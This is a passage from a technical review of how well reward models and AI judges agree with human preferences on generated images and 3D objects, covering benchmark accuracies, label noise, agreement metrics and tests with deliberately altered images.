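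HPSv3 and PickScore did much worse than these judges. Kan and colleagues report accuracies of 60.2% for HPSv3 and 57.6% for PickScore, compared with 69.2% for a newer specialised model, UnifiedReward-Flex-8B. HPSv3 did only about as well as one would by always picking the image from the generator with the better overall record. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-Image-1 won 60.4% of its comparisons, and FLUX, the weakest of the eight generators, won 36.8%. If the Bradley–Terry model held and every pair of generators met equally often, picking by record would be right about 59% of the time. This is a rough estimate, but it makes HPSv3's score weak evidence that the model can judge individual images.

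On GenAI-Bench, HPSv3 scores 70.9%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.8%) and GPT-5.4 (64.2%), although both beat it by more than seven points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. GPT-4.1 is 6.0 points ahead of UnifiedReward-7B on Multimodal RewardBench 2 but 7.4 points behind it on GenAI-Bench. One possible reason is that the two specialised models, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward-7B, learned their preferences from older images. A developer choosing a reward model by its score could pick a different one depending on which benchmark they used.

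Kan and colleagues' model, RubricRM, scores 72.0% on the text-to-image pairs. For each prompt, it first writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to one. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the image with the higher weighted total wins. The smaller version of the model scored 5.0 points lower when trained on the same preferences without these written criteria, so the gain does not come from extra pairs alone. The comparison with other reward models may favour RubricRM, because its training data includes pairs from EvalMuse. EvalMuse also supplied 390 of the benchmark's prompts, so RubricRM may have seen some of those prompts during training.

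Multimodal RewardBench 2 has a separate set of 1,000 pairs for image editing, where the differences between groups are clearer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.9% overall, 84.6% on the 114 pairs that involve adding text to an image, and 68.5% on the 178 pairs that involve combining several images. This 16-point gap is more than three times its standard error. All 16 judges did best on the text edits, perhaps because a misspelt word is easy to recognise. These figures should not be used as estimates of text-to-image accuracy, because an editing judge also has to check whether the edit changed anything it should have left alone.

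### Anatomy, composition and style

Rating each quality separately can show which faults a judge misses, unlike sorting pairs by prompt source. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare images from 14 open generators. One person rated each pair, giving an overall rating and separate ones for aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were there. Several multimodal language models then answered the same questions.

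The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_a is the share of ratings that match and p_e is the share that would match by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Overall, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.176 and PickScore 0.164. GPT-4o's kappa was highest for objects, at 0.229, and lowest for style, at 0.110, with anatomy in between at 0.152.

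These values are low partly because ratings on a five-point scale had to match exactly. Their order is more informative than their size. GPT-4o agreed with people most on objects, the attribute least related to which image they preferred. It was the only attribute on which people's ratings did not correlate with their overall ratings.

To study the attributes one at a time, the team built sets of single images with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered 50,000 human figures from a 3D body model and set the joints of half of them outside the normal range. For composition, they placed two household objects in a known direction from each other, and for style they generated images in six styles. A human evaluator answered a random sample of the questions in each set. The team also fine-tuned its own models on these data:

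| Question about a single image | Human evaluator | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 57.6% | 51.6% |
| Is the stated direction right? | 99% | 91.2% | 75.2% |
| Is the stated style right? | 79% | 81.8% | 61.8% |

Fine-tuned models nearly matched the human evaluator on composition and did better on style, but on anatomy the best model was still about 20 points behind. GPT-4o and the other general models did little better than chance. They often marked vigorous but possible poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable estimates, but their accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%.

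The paper describes anatomy as easy for people, but a human evaluator got more than a fifth of the answers wrong. Even so, the gap between people and models is large. It is less certain that this gap applies to preference pairs, because the figures were plain renderings of a body model, and a bent limb in a generated photograph may look quite different. The general models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

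### Criteria that change with the task

An overall preference label can hide the fact that different criteria favour different images. Someone making a poster may choose the image with readable text, while someone illustrating a story may choose the one with the better facial expression, and a single label for the pair cannot match both choices.

In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem. One annotator proposed five criteria for a pair of images, and others revised the list until three in a row made no changes. Annotators then chose the better image under each criterion and overall, with ties allowed. The test set has 822 pairs and includes only labels that more than 80% of annotators agreed on. The team reports that the winner depends on the criterion in 35.4% of cases.

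Qian and colleagues report that HPSv3 matches 73.2% of the overall preferences, but only 51.1% of the labels on the 262 pairs with one stated criterion. Their own model, DyCoRM, matches 79.1% and 69.7%. DyCoRM was trained to compare images under a given criterion. For HPSv3, they added the criterion to the end of the image prompt, a format that was not in its training data. Its low score could therefore result from a failure to apply the criterion, even if it can detect the difference that the criterion describes.

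The numbers may also be unreliable. On the single-criterion pairs, 14 of the 16 models compared with DyCoRM score exactly 1.3 points lower when the second image wins than when the first does, and exactly 7.6 points lower on ties. Independent measurements of different models would not produce such identical gaps. The general models reportedly get about half of the ties right, although their instructions allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. Elsewhere, the paper gives HPSv3 an accuracy of 66.8% and a kappa of 0.646, but with two equally common labels, that accuracy would mean a kappa of about 0.34. The supplement still contains instructions to replace placeholders with final values.

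The reported drop is plausible, since nobody trained HPSv3 to follow a criterion. But the size of the drop needs confirmation by another team.

### Checking the subjects of an image one question at a time

A reward model can also check an image against a list of questions, which should help it catch faults that an overall impression might miss. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Jev Rewards* on prompts that come with reference images, such as a request to show a particular person holding a particular dog. A generator may draw the right person holding the wrong dog, with the right dog standing nearby. Separate checks for the subjects and the action would all pass, because both subjects are in the picture and the person is holding a dog.

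The team's questions cover an action and its subjects together. For example, the answer to "Does the reference person hold the reference dog?" is yes only if the person, the dog and the holding are all correct. GPT-5.4 writes the questions from the prompt and the reference images before the generator makes any images, so the same questions apply to every candidate. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters then answers them. Its probability of yes is σ(z_yes − z_no), where z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the two answers. The image's reward is the average of these probabilities.

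After training on 2,477 labelled examples, this model answered single questions with a balanced accuracy of 95.24% on 936 test examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on yes cases and its accuracy on no cases.

Ranking whole images was much harder. Li and colleagues compared the rewards with blind human rankings on 21 tasks with four candidate images each, giving six pairs per task and 126 in total. The question-based reward agreed with people on 63.49% of pairs (80). A larger, 27-billion-parameter model that scored each image directly agreed on 60.32% (76). An untrained 4-billion-parameter model that also scored images directly reached 59.13%.

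A difference of four pairs is weak evidence. The six pairs from each task share the same four images, so they are not independent. To account for this, the team resampled whole tasks when computing 95% confidence intervals. The interval is −8.33 to 16.67 percentage points for the advantage over the larger model and −2.38 to 11.51 for the advantage over the small model, so both include zero.

The question-based reward also failed to reduce severe identity errors, the fault that motivated it. These errors occurred in 47.62% of its top-ranked images, against 45.24% for direct scoring by the larger model, a difference of only half a task out of 21. The question-based reward scored higher at choosing the image that people ranked first, with 42.86% against 39.29%. But when the team left out tasks in which every candidate was unacceptable, the larger model scored higher, with 37.50% against 33.33%.

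Averaging is one possible reason. If a task has seven questions, failing one lowers the reward by at most a seventh, and an attractive image can make up the difference on the other six. An image of the wrong dog may fail several questions at once, which lowers its reward further, but averaging doesn't guarantee that it scores below an image of the right dog.

Li and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the answers. The first averages the answers within each type of question, then averages the types equally. The paper calls this a category mean, but its categories are types of question about one image, not groups of test pairs. The second gives the category mean a weight of 0.75 and the average of the worst type a weight of 0.25. Both methods agreed with people on 65.08% of the 126 pairs, two pairs more than the simple average. On a separate set of 48 pairs from eight tasks, the simple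 average and the category mean both agreed with people on 68.75%, and the second method agreed on one pair fewer. These results do not show that extra weight on the worst type helps.

The team used the simple average to train an image generator for 30 updates. On 897 hand-picked tasks, the generator's score rose from 41.78 to 52.50 out of 100, compared with 51.84 when the larger model supplied the reward. The simple average's biggest lead, 1.75 points, was on tasks where people interact with objects, as might be expected from training questions about who is holding what. However, each result comes from a single training run, and GPT-5.4 both wrote the training questions and scored the finished images, which people have not yet judged.

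### Weak models and doubtful labels

A low category accuracy can come from the model or from the labels. Suppose a model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly and a share e of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, the same as a model that is right 70% of the time would score on perfect labels. If wrong labels are more common in one category than in others, the model will seem weaker there.

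Some widely used test sets contain wrong labels. Kan and colleagues found pairs in GenAI-Bench with mismatched images and others with incorrect preferences. They removed the pairs that voters had called a tie or "both bad", then asked three experts to relabel the rest. GenAI-Bench-Verified contains only the pairs for which all three experts agreed with the original label.

Most judges gained about ten points from this filter. HPSv3 rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, PickScore from 70.0% to 79.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 73.9% to 84.8%. The filter removes wrong labels, but it also removes pairs on which reasonable people differ. If HPSv3 were right on 81% of all the pairs, about 16% of the original labels would have to be wrong to bring its score down to 70.9%. The gap could also arise without any wrong labels, if a third of the pairs were so ambiguous that HPSv3 could only guess. Both causes probably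 contribute, but the two accuracies are not enough to work out the proportions.

Cleaning the labels revealed that UnifiedReward-9B was much weaker than PickScore, a difference that noise in the original set had hidden. UnifiedReward-9B scored 69.2% on the original pairs, less than a point behind PickScore, but only 72.8% on the verified pairs, more than six points behind. Three experts support each remaining label, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain its errors on the verified pairs.

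Measured accuracy also depends on the testing procedure, and published figures for the same model and benchmark can differ considerably. For Qwen3-VL-8B on GenAI-Bench, Kan and colleagues report 63.3% and Wang and colleagues report 55.1%. The treatment of ties and the instructions given to the model may each explain part of the gap. An eight-point difference between two categories therefore means little if the categories were tested under different rules.

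On the 111 WISE pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-4o scored 52.3%, close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro matched 71.2% of the same labels, which would be very unlikely if the labels were arbitrary. GPT-4o's low score must therefore be mostly due to the model rather than the labels.

Parthasarathy and colleagues checked the labels more directly by having college students rate some of the pairs that AI researchers had rated. The two groups agreed with a kappa between 0.34 and 0.70, depending on the attribute, while GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers never exceeded 0.23. People with different backgrounds often judged these images the same way, so the labels contained information that GPT-4o missed.

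Some tests avoid the problem by using questions with a known answer. Su and colleagues gave models an image with one correct and one incorrect description. HPSv3 chose the correct description 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the model its developers had trained it from. These tests can show that a model interprets images incorrectly, but not how often those errors change which image it scores higher.

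None of this explains Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the WISE pairs, because no other judge did better. Three new annotators could each compare all 111 pairs, giving 333 judgments. If they matched the existing labels 95% of the time, the remaining errors would be the model's, but if they matched only 75% of the time, a score of 71.2% would be close to what one person can achieve.

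## Accuracy on human-labelled 3D pairs, split by quality, object and view

Developers have trained reward models, including Reward3D (2024) and 3DGen-Score (2025), on people's choices between pairs of generated 3D objects. Their developers report how well Reward3D ranks whole generators and how well 3DGen-Score agrees with people on each quality dimension. Neither team reports accuracy by object type or view.

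### How Reward3D was trained

In *DreamReward*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 captions of 3D objects and generated up to ten objects from each. Complicated prompts often produced collapsed shapes, so the team filtered the results, leaving 2,530 prompts and 25,304 pairs to compare.

Annotators rated each object from 1 to 6 on its match to the prompt, its overall quality and its consistency between views. The average of the three ratings decided the ranking, so high scores on two of them can outweigh a serious fault in the third. For example, if a corgi with a second face gets 5 for match, 6 for quality and 2 for consistency, and a plainer corgi with a normal head gets 4, 3 and 5, the averages are 4.33 and 4.00. The two-faced corgi is then ranked higher, and the reward model is trained to prefer it.

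The paper names only one generator for these objects, MVDream, which produces several views at once so that they fit together. With only one generator, Reward3D could not learn to pick winners by recognising the better generator's style. But second faces were probably uncommon among MVDream's objects, which would leave Reward3D few pairs to learn about them from.

Reward3D is a modified version of ImageReward, a 2023 reward model for images. It takes the prompt, several rendered views and their camera positions, and returns one score. It overfitted quickly, so the team kept most of ImageReward's layers fixed during training.

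### Five generators in the right order

Ye and colleagues tested Reward3D on whole generators. They ran five existing text-to-3D systems and their own, DreamReward, on 110 prompts and judged the results themselves. The six systems' human wins total 1,650, which is 110 prompts times the 15 possible pairs of systems, so the team must have judged every pair.

| Generator | Human wins out of 550 | Average Reward3D score | Average ImageReward score |
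|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream | 375 | 0.246 | −0.541 |
| Latent-NeRF | 287 | −0.012 | −0.350 |
| ProlificDreamer | 246 | −0.195 | −0.639 |
| Fantasia3D | 167 | −1.582 | −1.521 |
| DreamFusion | 97 | −1.597 | −1.489 |

The paper compares the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. Reward3D puts the five generators in the same order as people, so every d is zero and ρ is 1.00. The calculation leaves out DreamReward, as it should, because the team had used Reward3D to optimise DreamReward's objects.

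A random order of five generators has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct, so luck is unlikely to explain Reward3D's perfect correlation. But the task was not hard. GPTEval3D, which uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to compare objects, also reached 1.00. ImageReward, which was not trained on 3D objects, reached 0.80, with two pairs of neighbouring generators swapped. Reward3D scored Fantasia3D and DreamFusion only 0.015 points apart, and the opposite order would have lowered its correlation to 0.90.

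A reward model can rank generators perfectly and still score individual objects inaccurately. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 70% of prompts, and a reward model scores A higher on 60%, independently of people's choices. The two agree on only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of pairs. Over 110 prompts, the model would still give A more wins than B about 98% of the time.

A reward model could score considerably better than 54% just by recognising the generator. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the human win totals suggests that always choosing the generator with more wins would be right on roughly 74% of the pairs among these five generators. This rule would also have a rank correlation of 1.00 with the human ranking.

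The paper gives only the win totals from the team's 1,650 judgements, though these judgements would have been enough to calculate Reward3D's pairwise accuracy, overall and for different kinds of prompt. It also reports no accuracy on held-out pairs from the annotated dataset.

### Two objects with one view replaced

The paper's most direct evidence about views is a pair of examples. Ye and colleagues replaced one rendered view in each of two 3D results. One replacement did not fit the other views, and the other gave the object an extra face. Reward3D scored both altered sets lower than the originals.

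The team chose the two examples by hand, and a model that guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time. The examples are also easier than a typical Janus case. A replaced view may not match the colours or outline of its neighbours, and Reward3D could lower the score for that reason alone. In a real case, the optimiser has built the second face into the shape, so the side views show parts of both faces and all the renders are consistent with each other.

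The altered set was also the same as the original in every other view, so Reward3D only had to detect some difference and score the altered set slightly lower. When people compare two separately generated corgis, the one with the extra face may have better fur and colours, and a small penalty for the face would not be enough to rank it below the other.

### How people voted in 3DGen-Bench

3DGen-Bench covers more generators than Reward3D's training data and has separate votes for each quality dimension. Zhang and colleagues ran nine text-to-3D generators on 510 text prompts and 13 image-to-3D generators on 510 images. This gave 11,220 objects and about 58,000 possible pairs. They sampled 13,680 of these pairs for expert annotation.

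Annotators watched three 360° videos of each object, showing the finished object, its bare shape without colours, and its normal map. A normal map uses colour to show which way each part of the surface faces, which makes bumps and dents easier to see. The annotators then voted on geometry plausibility, geometry details, texture quality, how well the texture fits the geometry, and match to the prompt.

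A full rotation lets annotators see a fault on the back of an object, though perhaps only briefly. The team paid 47 annotators $6 an hour and spent about $4,700 in total, or about 780 hours of work. In that time, the annotators judged pairs about 23,000 times and rated single objects about 25,000 times, counting repeats. They averaged roughly a minute per item, and each pair came with six videos and five questions.

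To catch careless votes, Zhang and colleagues labelled 287 pairs themselves and checked how often annotators chose the opposite side. They also gave just over half of the annotation packs to two people working separately, and looked for annotators who voted "Tie" or "Both bad" suspiciously often. They used these checks to reduce the votes to 68,400, one for each pair and question. The paper does not report the disagreement rates, which would also have been useful as a human ceiling on accuracy.

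### An agreement score that depends on confidence

Zhang and colleagues do not count correctly ranked pairs. They turn a model's two scores into a probability p that the left object wins, using a softmax, and compare it with the human vote q. The vote is 1 if people chose the left object, 0 if they chose the right one and 0.5 for a tie. The measure is the average over all pairs of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

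For pairs where people chose a winner, the score is the probability the model gave to that winner. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.51 therefore give different scores, although plain accuracy would count both as correct.

The difference can be large. Suppose two models both have an accuracy of 75%. If the first model's scores for the two objects in a pair always differ by 2, its probability for the object it prefers is σ(2) = 0.88, and its soft agreement is 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.69. If the second model's scores always differ by 0.02, the probability is 0.505 and the soft agreement is 0.5025. Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would raise its soft agreement to 0.69 without changing any rankings.

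Soft agreement also rewards overconfidence. If people choose the left object in 70% of similar pairs, a model that gives that object a 70% probability scores 0.58 on average, while one that gives it 100% scores 0.70.

On text-to-3D, 3DGen-Score has an average soft agreement of 0.725. This value depends on the model's confidence as well as on how many pairs it ranks correctly, so it is compatible with a wide range of accuracies. Leaving ties aside, a model could get 0.725 by ranking every pair correctly with modest confidence, or by ranking only 45% correctly if it was fully confident on those pairs and only slightly favoured the wrong object on the rest. These are extreme cases, and the true accuracy is probably well above 45%. Because soft agreement does not determine accuracy, the value cannot be compared with the 0.88 accuracy that Gen3DEval reports for its filtered pairs.

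The results for two image reward models suggest that scaling did affect the comparison. HPS v2.1, a later version of HPS v2, has a soft agreement of only 0.505, against 0.645 for PickScore. Yet when the nine generators are ranked by average score, HPS v2.1's ranking is closer to the human ranking than PickScore's on all five quality dimensions. Random scores would be unlikely to produce that result. On 120 pairs from Ye and colleagues' dataset, the order reverses, with 0.675 for HPS v2.1 and 0.505 for PickScore. Either different scaling in the two tests or swapped labels in one of the tables would explain the reversal.

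Ties cause another problem, because a tied pair always contributes exactly 0.5, whatever the model predicts. Zhang and colleagues treat "Both bad" as a tie. If two corgis each have a second face and people reject both, a reward model that strongly prefers one of them gets the same 0.5 as a model that rates them equally.

### Match to the prompt is the weakest dimension

3DGen-Score does worst on match to the prompt, both for individual pairs and for the ranking of generators:

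| Quality dimension | Soft agreement, text-to-3D | Kendall's τ, text-to-3D | Generator pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Soft agreement, image-to-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry plausibility | 0.729 | 0.667 | 6 | 0.777 |
| Geometry details | 0.707 | 0.556 | 8 | 0.768 |
| Texture quality | 0.760 | 0.889 | 2 | 0.778 |
| Fit of texture to geometry | 0.764 | 0.944 | 1 | 0.798 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.667 | 0.500 | 9 | 0.712 |
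| Average | 0.725 | 0.711 | 5.2 | 0.767 |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. With nine generators there are 36 pairs of generators, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 36.

A τ of 0.50 means the model orders 27 pairs as people do and reverses nine. One extra reversal lowers τ by 0.056, so differences of that size between models mean very little.

Match to the prompt may really be harder to judge. A prompt such as "three green apples on the table" requires checking a number, a colour and a position. 3DGen-Score reduces the whole prompt to one vector and multiplies it by a vector for the rendered views, so it doesn't check any of these separately. CLIP, PickScore, GPTEval3D and the team's other evaluator, 3DGen-Eval, also have their lowest soft agreement on this dimension.

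Ties may also explain the lower agreement on match. When both objects are recognisably what the prompt describes, annotators may vote for a tie on match while still preferring one object's texture. If 3DGen-Score were as accurate on match as on the fit of texture to geometry, and annotators never voted for a tie on fit, ties on 37% of pairs would be enough to lower its agreement on match from 0.764 to 0.667. The paper doesn't report a tie rate for each dimension, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from ties.

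The generators are also closer together on match to the prompt, so they are harder to rank. Zhang and colleagues turned the expert votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a side that is Δ points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of the time. On fit of texture to geometry, the best and worst generators are 616 points apart, so the best should win 97% of their comparisons. On match to the prompt, the gap is 329 points, or 87%. Some generators are almost tied on match, such as Latent-NeRF, which is less than two points ahead of Shap-E, and a reward model that reverses those two makes only a very small error.

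The rank correlations on match also look unstable. Ranking the generators by CLIP score gives a τ of 0.333 in the main results but 0.889 in the paper's appendix. The appendix concerns a model trained on annotators' numerical scores, so its human ranking may come from those scores instead of the votes. If so, CLIP's τ depends heavily on whether the same annotators voted or gave scores. The τ of 0.50 for 3DGen-Score is therefore weak evidence without the soft agreement.

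### Judging pairs and ranking generators

A reward model can be better than another at judging pairs and worse at ranking generators. 3DGen-Eval is a vision-language model that compares two objects and explains its choice. It agrees less well with people than 3DGen-Score on pairs, but it does better at ordering generators by the quality of their geometry:

| Model | Geometry details, soft agreement | Geometry details, pairs reversed | Geometry plausibility, soft agreement | Geometry plausibility, pairs reversed |
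|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DGen-Score | 0.707 | 8 | 0.729 | 6 |
| 3DGen-Eval | 0.665 | 5 | 0.687 | 5 |
| CLIP | 0.640 | 7 | 0.666 | 6 |

CLIP has learned nothing from these votes, but it still orders the generators about as well as 3DGen-Score does on both dimensions.

3DGen-Score's weaker rankings could come from a consistent bias against one generator's style. If, for example, it scored one generator's smooth surfaces slightly too low, it could still order most pairs correctly, because most pairs don't involve that generator or aren't close. But the generator would fall below several others of similar quality in the ranking. This is only a possible explanation, because one or two reversals separate most of these models.

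Based on the rankings, Zhang and colleagues recommend 3DGen-Score for comparing generators in general, but 3DGen-Eval for geometry in text-to-3D. Choosing the best of several objects from the same generator requires judging pairs well, and 3DGen-Score has the higher pairwise agreement on all five dimensions. Whether it is better for this purpose is still uncertain, because the annotated pairs compare different generators and none of the results measures how well either model chooses between two objects from the same one.

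### What the results say about views

3DGen-Score takes four coloured renders and four normal maps, and it processes the views together so that it can detect inconsistencies between them.

For CLIP, PickScore, HPS v2.1 and the aesthetic scorer, the team scored four views separately and took the average. Averaging can favour an object that repeats its best side, as the earlier corgi example showed. On geometry plausibility, agreement is 0.729 for 3DGen-Score and 0.625 for PickScore. Some of that lead may come from processing the views together, but 3DGen-Score also uses normal maps and was trained on votes on the same generators that appear in the test. To isolate the effect of processing the views together, one would have to train the same network on the same votes with each view scored separately.

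Geometry plausibility is the closest criterion to a test for second faces, but the human ratings suggest that it also depends a good deal on other faults. People rated Magic3D highest on plausibility, with 1,144 Elo points, ahead of MVDream with 1,108. MVDream is designed to keep its views consistent, so it should have come first if second faces had decided most of the votes. A reward model could therefore do well on plausibility by recognising rough or broken shapes.

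In one of the paper's experiments, average agreement rose without any gain on plausibility. The team first trained 3DGen-Score's image encoders to match renders with prompts, then trained the model on the votes. Average agreement was 0.730 when the team kept the encoders fixed in the second stage and 0.750 when the encoders also learned from the votes. Agreement on texture quality rose from 0.735 to 0.771 and on geometry details from 0.714 to 0.747, while agreement on plausibility went from 0.759 to 0.757.

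Accuracy on plausibility did improve, from 0.715 to 0.754, in a separate test on objects from InstantMesh, a generator the model had not seen in training. That test has only 130 pairs, so the gain could be due to chance.

The averages in the two-stage experiment also combine text-to-3D and image-to-3D, weighted by the number of generators in each. The 0.750 average combines 0.725 for text prompts and 0.767 for image prompts. In *MVReward*, Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that comparing text-driven and image-driven generators together often leads to unfair evaluations, and they build their evaluation on a standard set of image prompts. Zhang and colleagues report the two separately in their main results, so the difference is visible.

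### Splitting 3DGen-Bench by object type

The prompts in 3DGen-Bench fall into six subjects: vehicles, animals, plants, food, indoor objects and outdoor objects. 3DGen-Bench balances its training and test sets across kinds of prompt but reports agreement only by quality dimension.

The test set is large enough for a rough split by subject. It contains a sixth of the prompts, or about 85 text prompts. If the team sampled pairs evenly, it has about 720 text-to-3D pairs, or about 120 per subject if the subjects are equally common. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for one subject would be about four percentage points, so the split would reveal a 15-point weakness on animals but not a five-point one.

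Accuracy on finer categories would be less reliable. Only 43 of the 510 text prompts state a number of objects, so the test set would contain about seven of them and about 60 pairs. The standard error would be about six points if the pairs were independent, but it would be larger because nine generators' attempts at the same seven prompts have a lot in common. A single badly worded prompt would also affect about a seventh of the category.

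The prompts, renders and votes are public, so other researchers could calculate accuracy for each subject without collecting new votes. Accuracy by view would need extra labels, because a vote against a corgi's geometry does not record whether the annotator objected to its face, its back or its missing tail.

### Giving the reward too much weight

Both teams also used their reward models to improve MVDream's objects. In each case, they subtracted a weighted reward from the usual loss of the optimisation procedure:

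L = L_SDS − λ r.

As in DreamFusion, L_SDS is the loss that pulls an object's renders towards the image model's estimates. The reward is r, and λ is its weight.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the effect of the weight λ with the prompt "A marble bust of a mouse with its mouth open, spewing fire". With λ at zero, the result had the subject but not the properties described in the prompt. With λ fixed at 10,000, the shape tended to collapse. They settled on a weight that adjusts itself to keep the reward and the ordinary loss at a similar size, which kept both the quality and the match to the prompt.

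Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with 3DGen-Score, using the average of its five scores as the reward. A small λ had little effect, a moderate one reduced noise and refined textures, and a large one made the objects start to collapse. They also tried each score alone and found that raising one often changed the others. Their evidence is pictures for a few prompts, without human votes on the results.

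The collapse could be reward hacking, in which the optimiser finds broken shapes that the reward model scores highly. It could also be ordinary instability, because a very large λ makes each update too big and overwhelms the loss that holds the object together. Telling these apart would require the reward scores of the collapsed objects, which would be high under reward hacking and low if the optimiser had failed to find shapes that the reward model favours.

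In DreamReward's first full test, its 110 objects ranked first on every GPTEval3D criterion, including 3D plausibility, where they scored 1,305 Elo points against 1,148 for MVDream. But Ye and colleagues noticed that the objects for some prompts had collapsed, so they changed λ and generated all 110 again.

They also asked 30 people to rate objects from six generators on 20 prompts, using a scale from 1 to 6. DreamReward scored higher than MVDream for match to the prompt (4.88 against 3.88) and quality (5.03 against 4.40), but slightly lower for consistency between views (5.30 against 5.38). MVDream's consistency score was already near the top of the scale, which left little room to improve, but the study provides no evidence that optimising for Reward3D makes the views more consistent.

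## Tests with deliberately altered images

A vote against a 3D object rarely records which fault decided it. Altered pairs avoid this problem because the evaluator chooses the fault. Suppose an image matches its prompt by showing a red cube on a blue sphere. The evaluator makes a copy in which the cube is green and scores both images with the reward model. The original should score higher, and no human vote is needed to label the pair.

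The detection rate for fault type k is the share of altered pairs of that type in which the score falls:

d_k = (1/n_k) · Σ 1[r(x, y) > r(x, y′)],

where n_k is the number of pairs with fault k, x is the prompt, y is the original and y′ is the altered copy. This is a category accuracy whose labels come from the way the evaluator made the pairs. Random scores give 50%, so a rate of 55% for green cubes would mean that the colour hardly affects the score.

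With altered images, rare faults are no harder to test than common ones. For example, human-labelled test sets contain very little Chinese text, but an evaluator can make 500 altered pairs with misspelt Chinese signs.

Editing can leave traces, such as a blurred patch, and a model may lower its score because of those traces rather than the fault. Testers can check for this with harmless edits, which change something the prompt left open. If the score falls for 65% of the green cubes but also for 60% of the harmlessly edited copies, most of the drops for the green cubes are reactions to the editing.

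### Replacing one view of a 3D object

The same method gives a rate for each viewpoint. An evaluator renders an object from V directions, replaces the picture from direction v with a faulty one and leaves the others alone. The detection rate for that view is the share of objects for which

r(x₁, …, x_v′, …, x_V) < r(x₁, …, x_v, …, x_V),

where x_v′ is the faulty picture. With 200 objects and four views, this takes 800 altered sets and gives four rates, each with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. All four rates come from the same objects, so a low rate for the back view cannot result from harder objects in that group.

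A model that scores each view separately and averages the scores would fail this test for second faces. In the earlier corgi example, replacing the correct corgi's back view with another picture of its face raises the average from 0.675 to 0.75, which counts as a miss.

DreamReward's two replaced views are a small test of this kind, but they provide too few examples to calculate a rate. An evaluator could keep the views consistent by adding the second face to the 3D model itself and rendering every view again. This would give a rate for faults at the back of the object rather than for one picture.

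### Objects in the wrong place

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, tested whether reward models detect when objects are in the wrong positions. GPT-5 wrote prompts describing spatial relations among several objects, then changed one to three of those relations. One prompt describes a stove with a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right, as well as a pot lid, a wooden spoon and a salt jar. The changed prompt swaps the pan and the kettle and keeps the other objects.

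One of three image generators then made both images, one from each prompt. Human reviewers discarded a pair if the first image did not match the original prompt or if the second had the same layout as the first. This left 365 pairs, about half of them with a single changed relation. A judge is correct if it prefers the first image for the original prompt.

| Judge | One relation changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
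|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 43.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 43.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.1% | 81.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 93.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

A model that guesses would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points on 365 pairs, so HPS v2.1, ImageReward and PickScore did no better than chance. HPSv3 did better but still got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

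Every judge did better when more relations had changed. A detection rate for "wrong positions" therefore depends on how severe the test's errors are, just as pooled accuracy depends on the mix of categories.

The team made its own reward model, SpatialScore, by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 pairs, which raised its accuracy by 36 points. The low scores of older reward models therefore don't show that reward models must miss such errors. But the training and test pairs came from the same three generators and the same way of changing prompts, so SpatialScore's narrow lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro may not hold for other images.

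The two images in each pair also differ in more than the positions. The generator made each one from scratch, so the kitchen with the swapped pan may have nicer light. Suppose the effects of these other differences on a model's score are normally distributed, and a swap lowers the score by a tenth of their standard deviation. The model then picks the correct image 54% of the time. It would pick correctly every time if the two images were otherwise identical.

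PickScore's 50.9% could therefore mean that positions do affect its score, but too little to overcome the ordinary variation between images. For best-of-N selection, that is nearly as bad as not detecting positions at all, because the candidates have the same kind of variation.

### The order in which a judge gets the images

Presentation order cannot affect ImageReward, PickScore or the HPS models, because they score one image at a time. It can affect vision-language models that receive both images and choose one. Tang and colleagues therefore ran these vision-language models twice on every pair, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the two accuracies.

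A judge might recognise the correct image in 60% of pairs and pick the first image in the rest. Its accuracy would be 100% if the correct image always came first and 60% if it always came second, an average of 80%. If it had to be right in both orders to get credit, as in the test of formal proofs described earlier, its score would be 60%.

Averaging removes the advantage of a favourable order, but it does not show how often the order decided the answer. Let c be the share of pairs that a judge gets right both times and o the share on which its choice depends on the order. The averaged accuracy is

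a = c + o/2.

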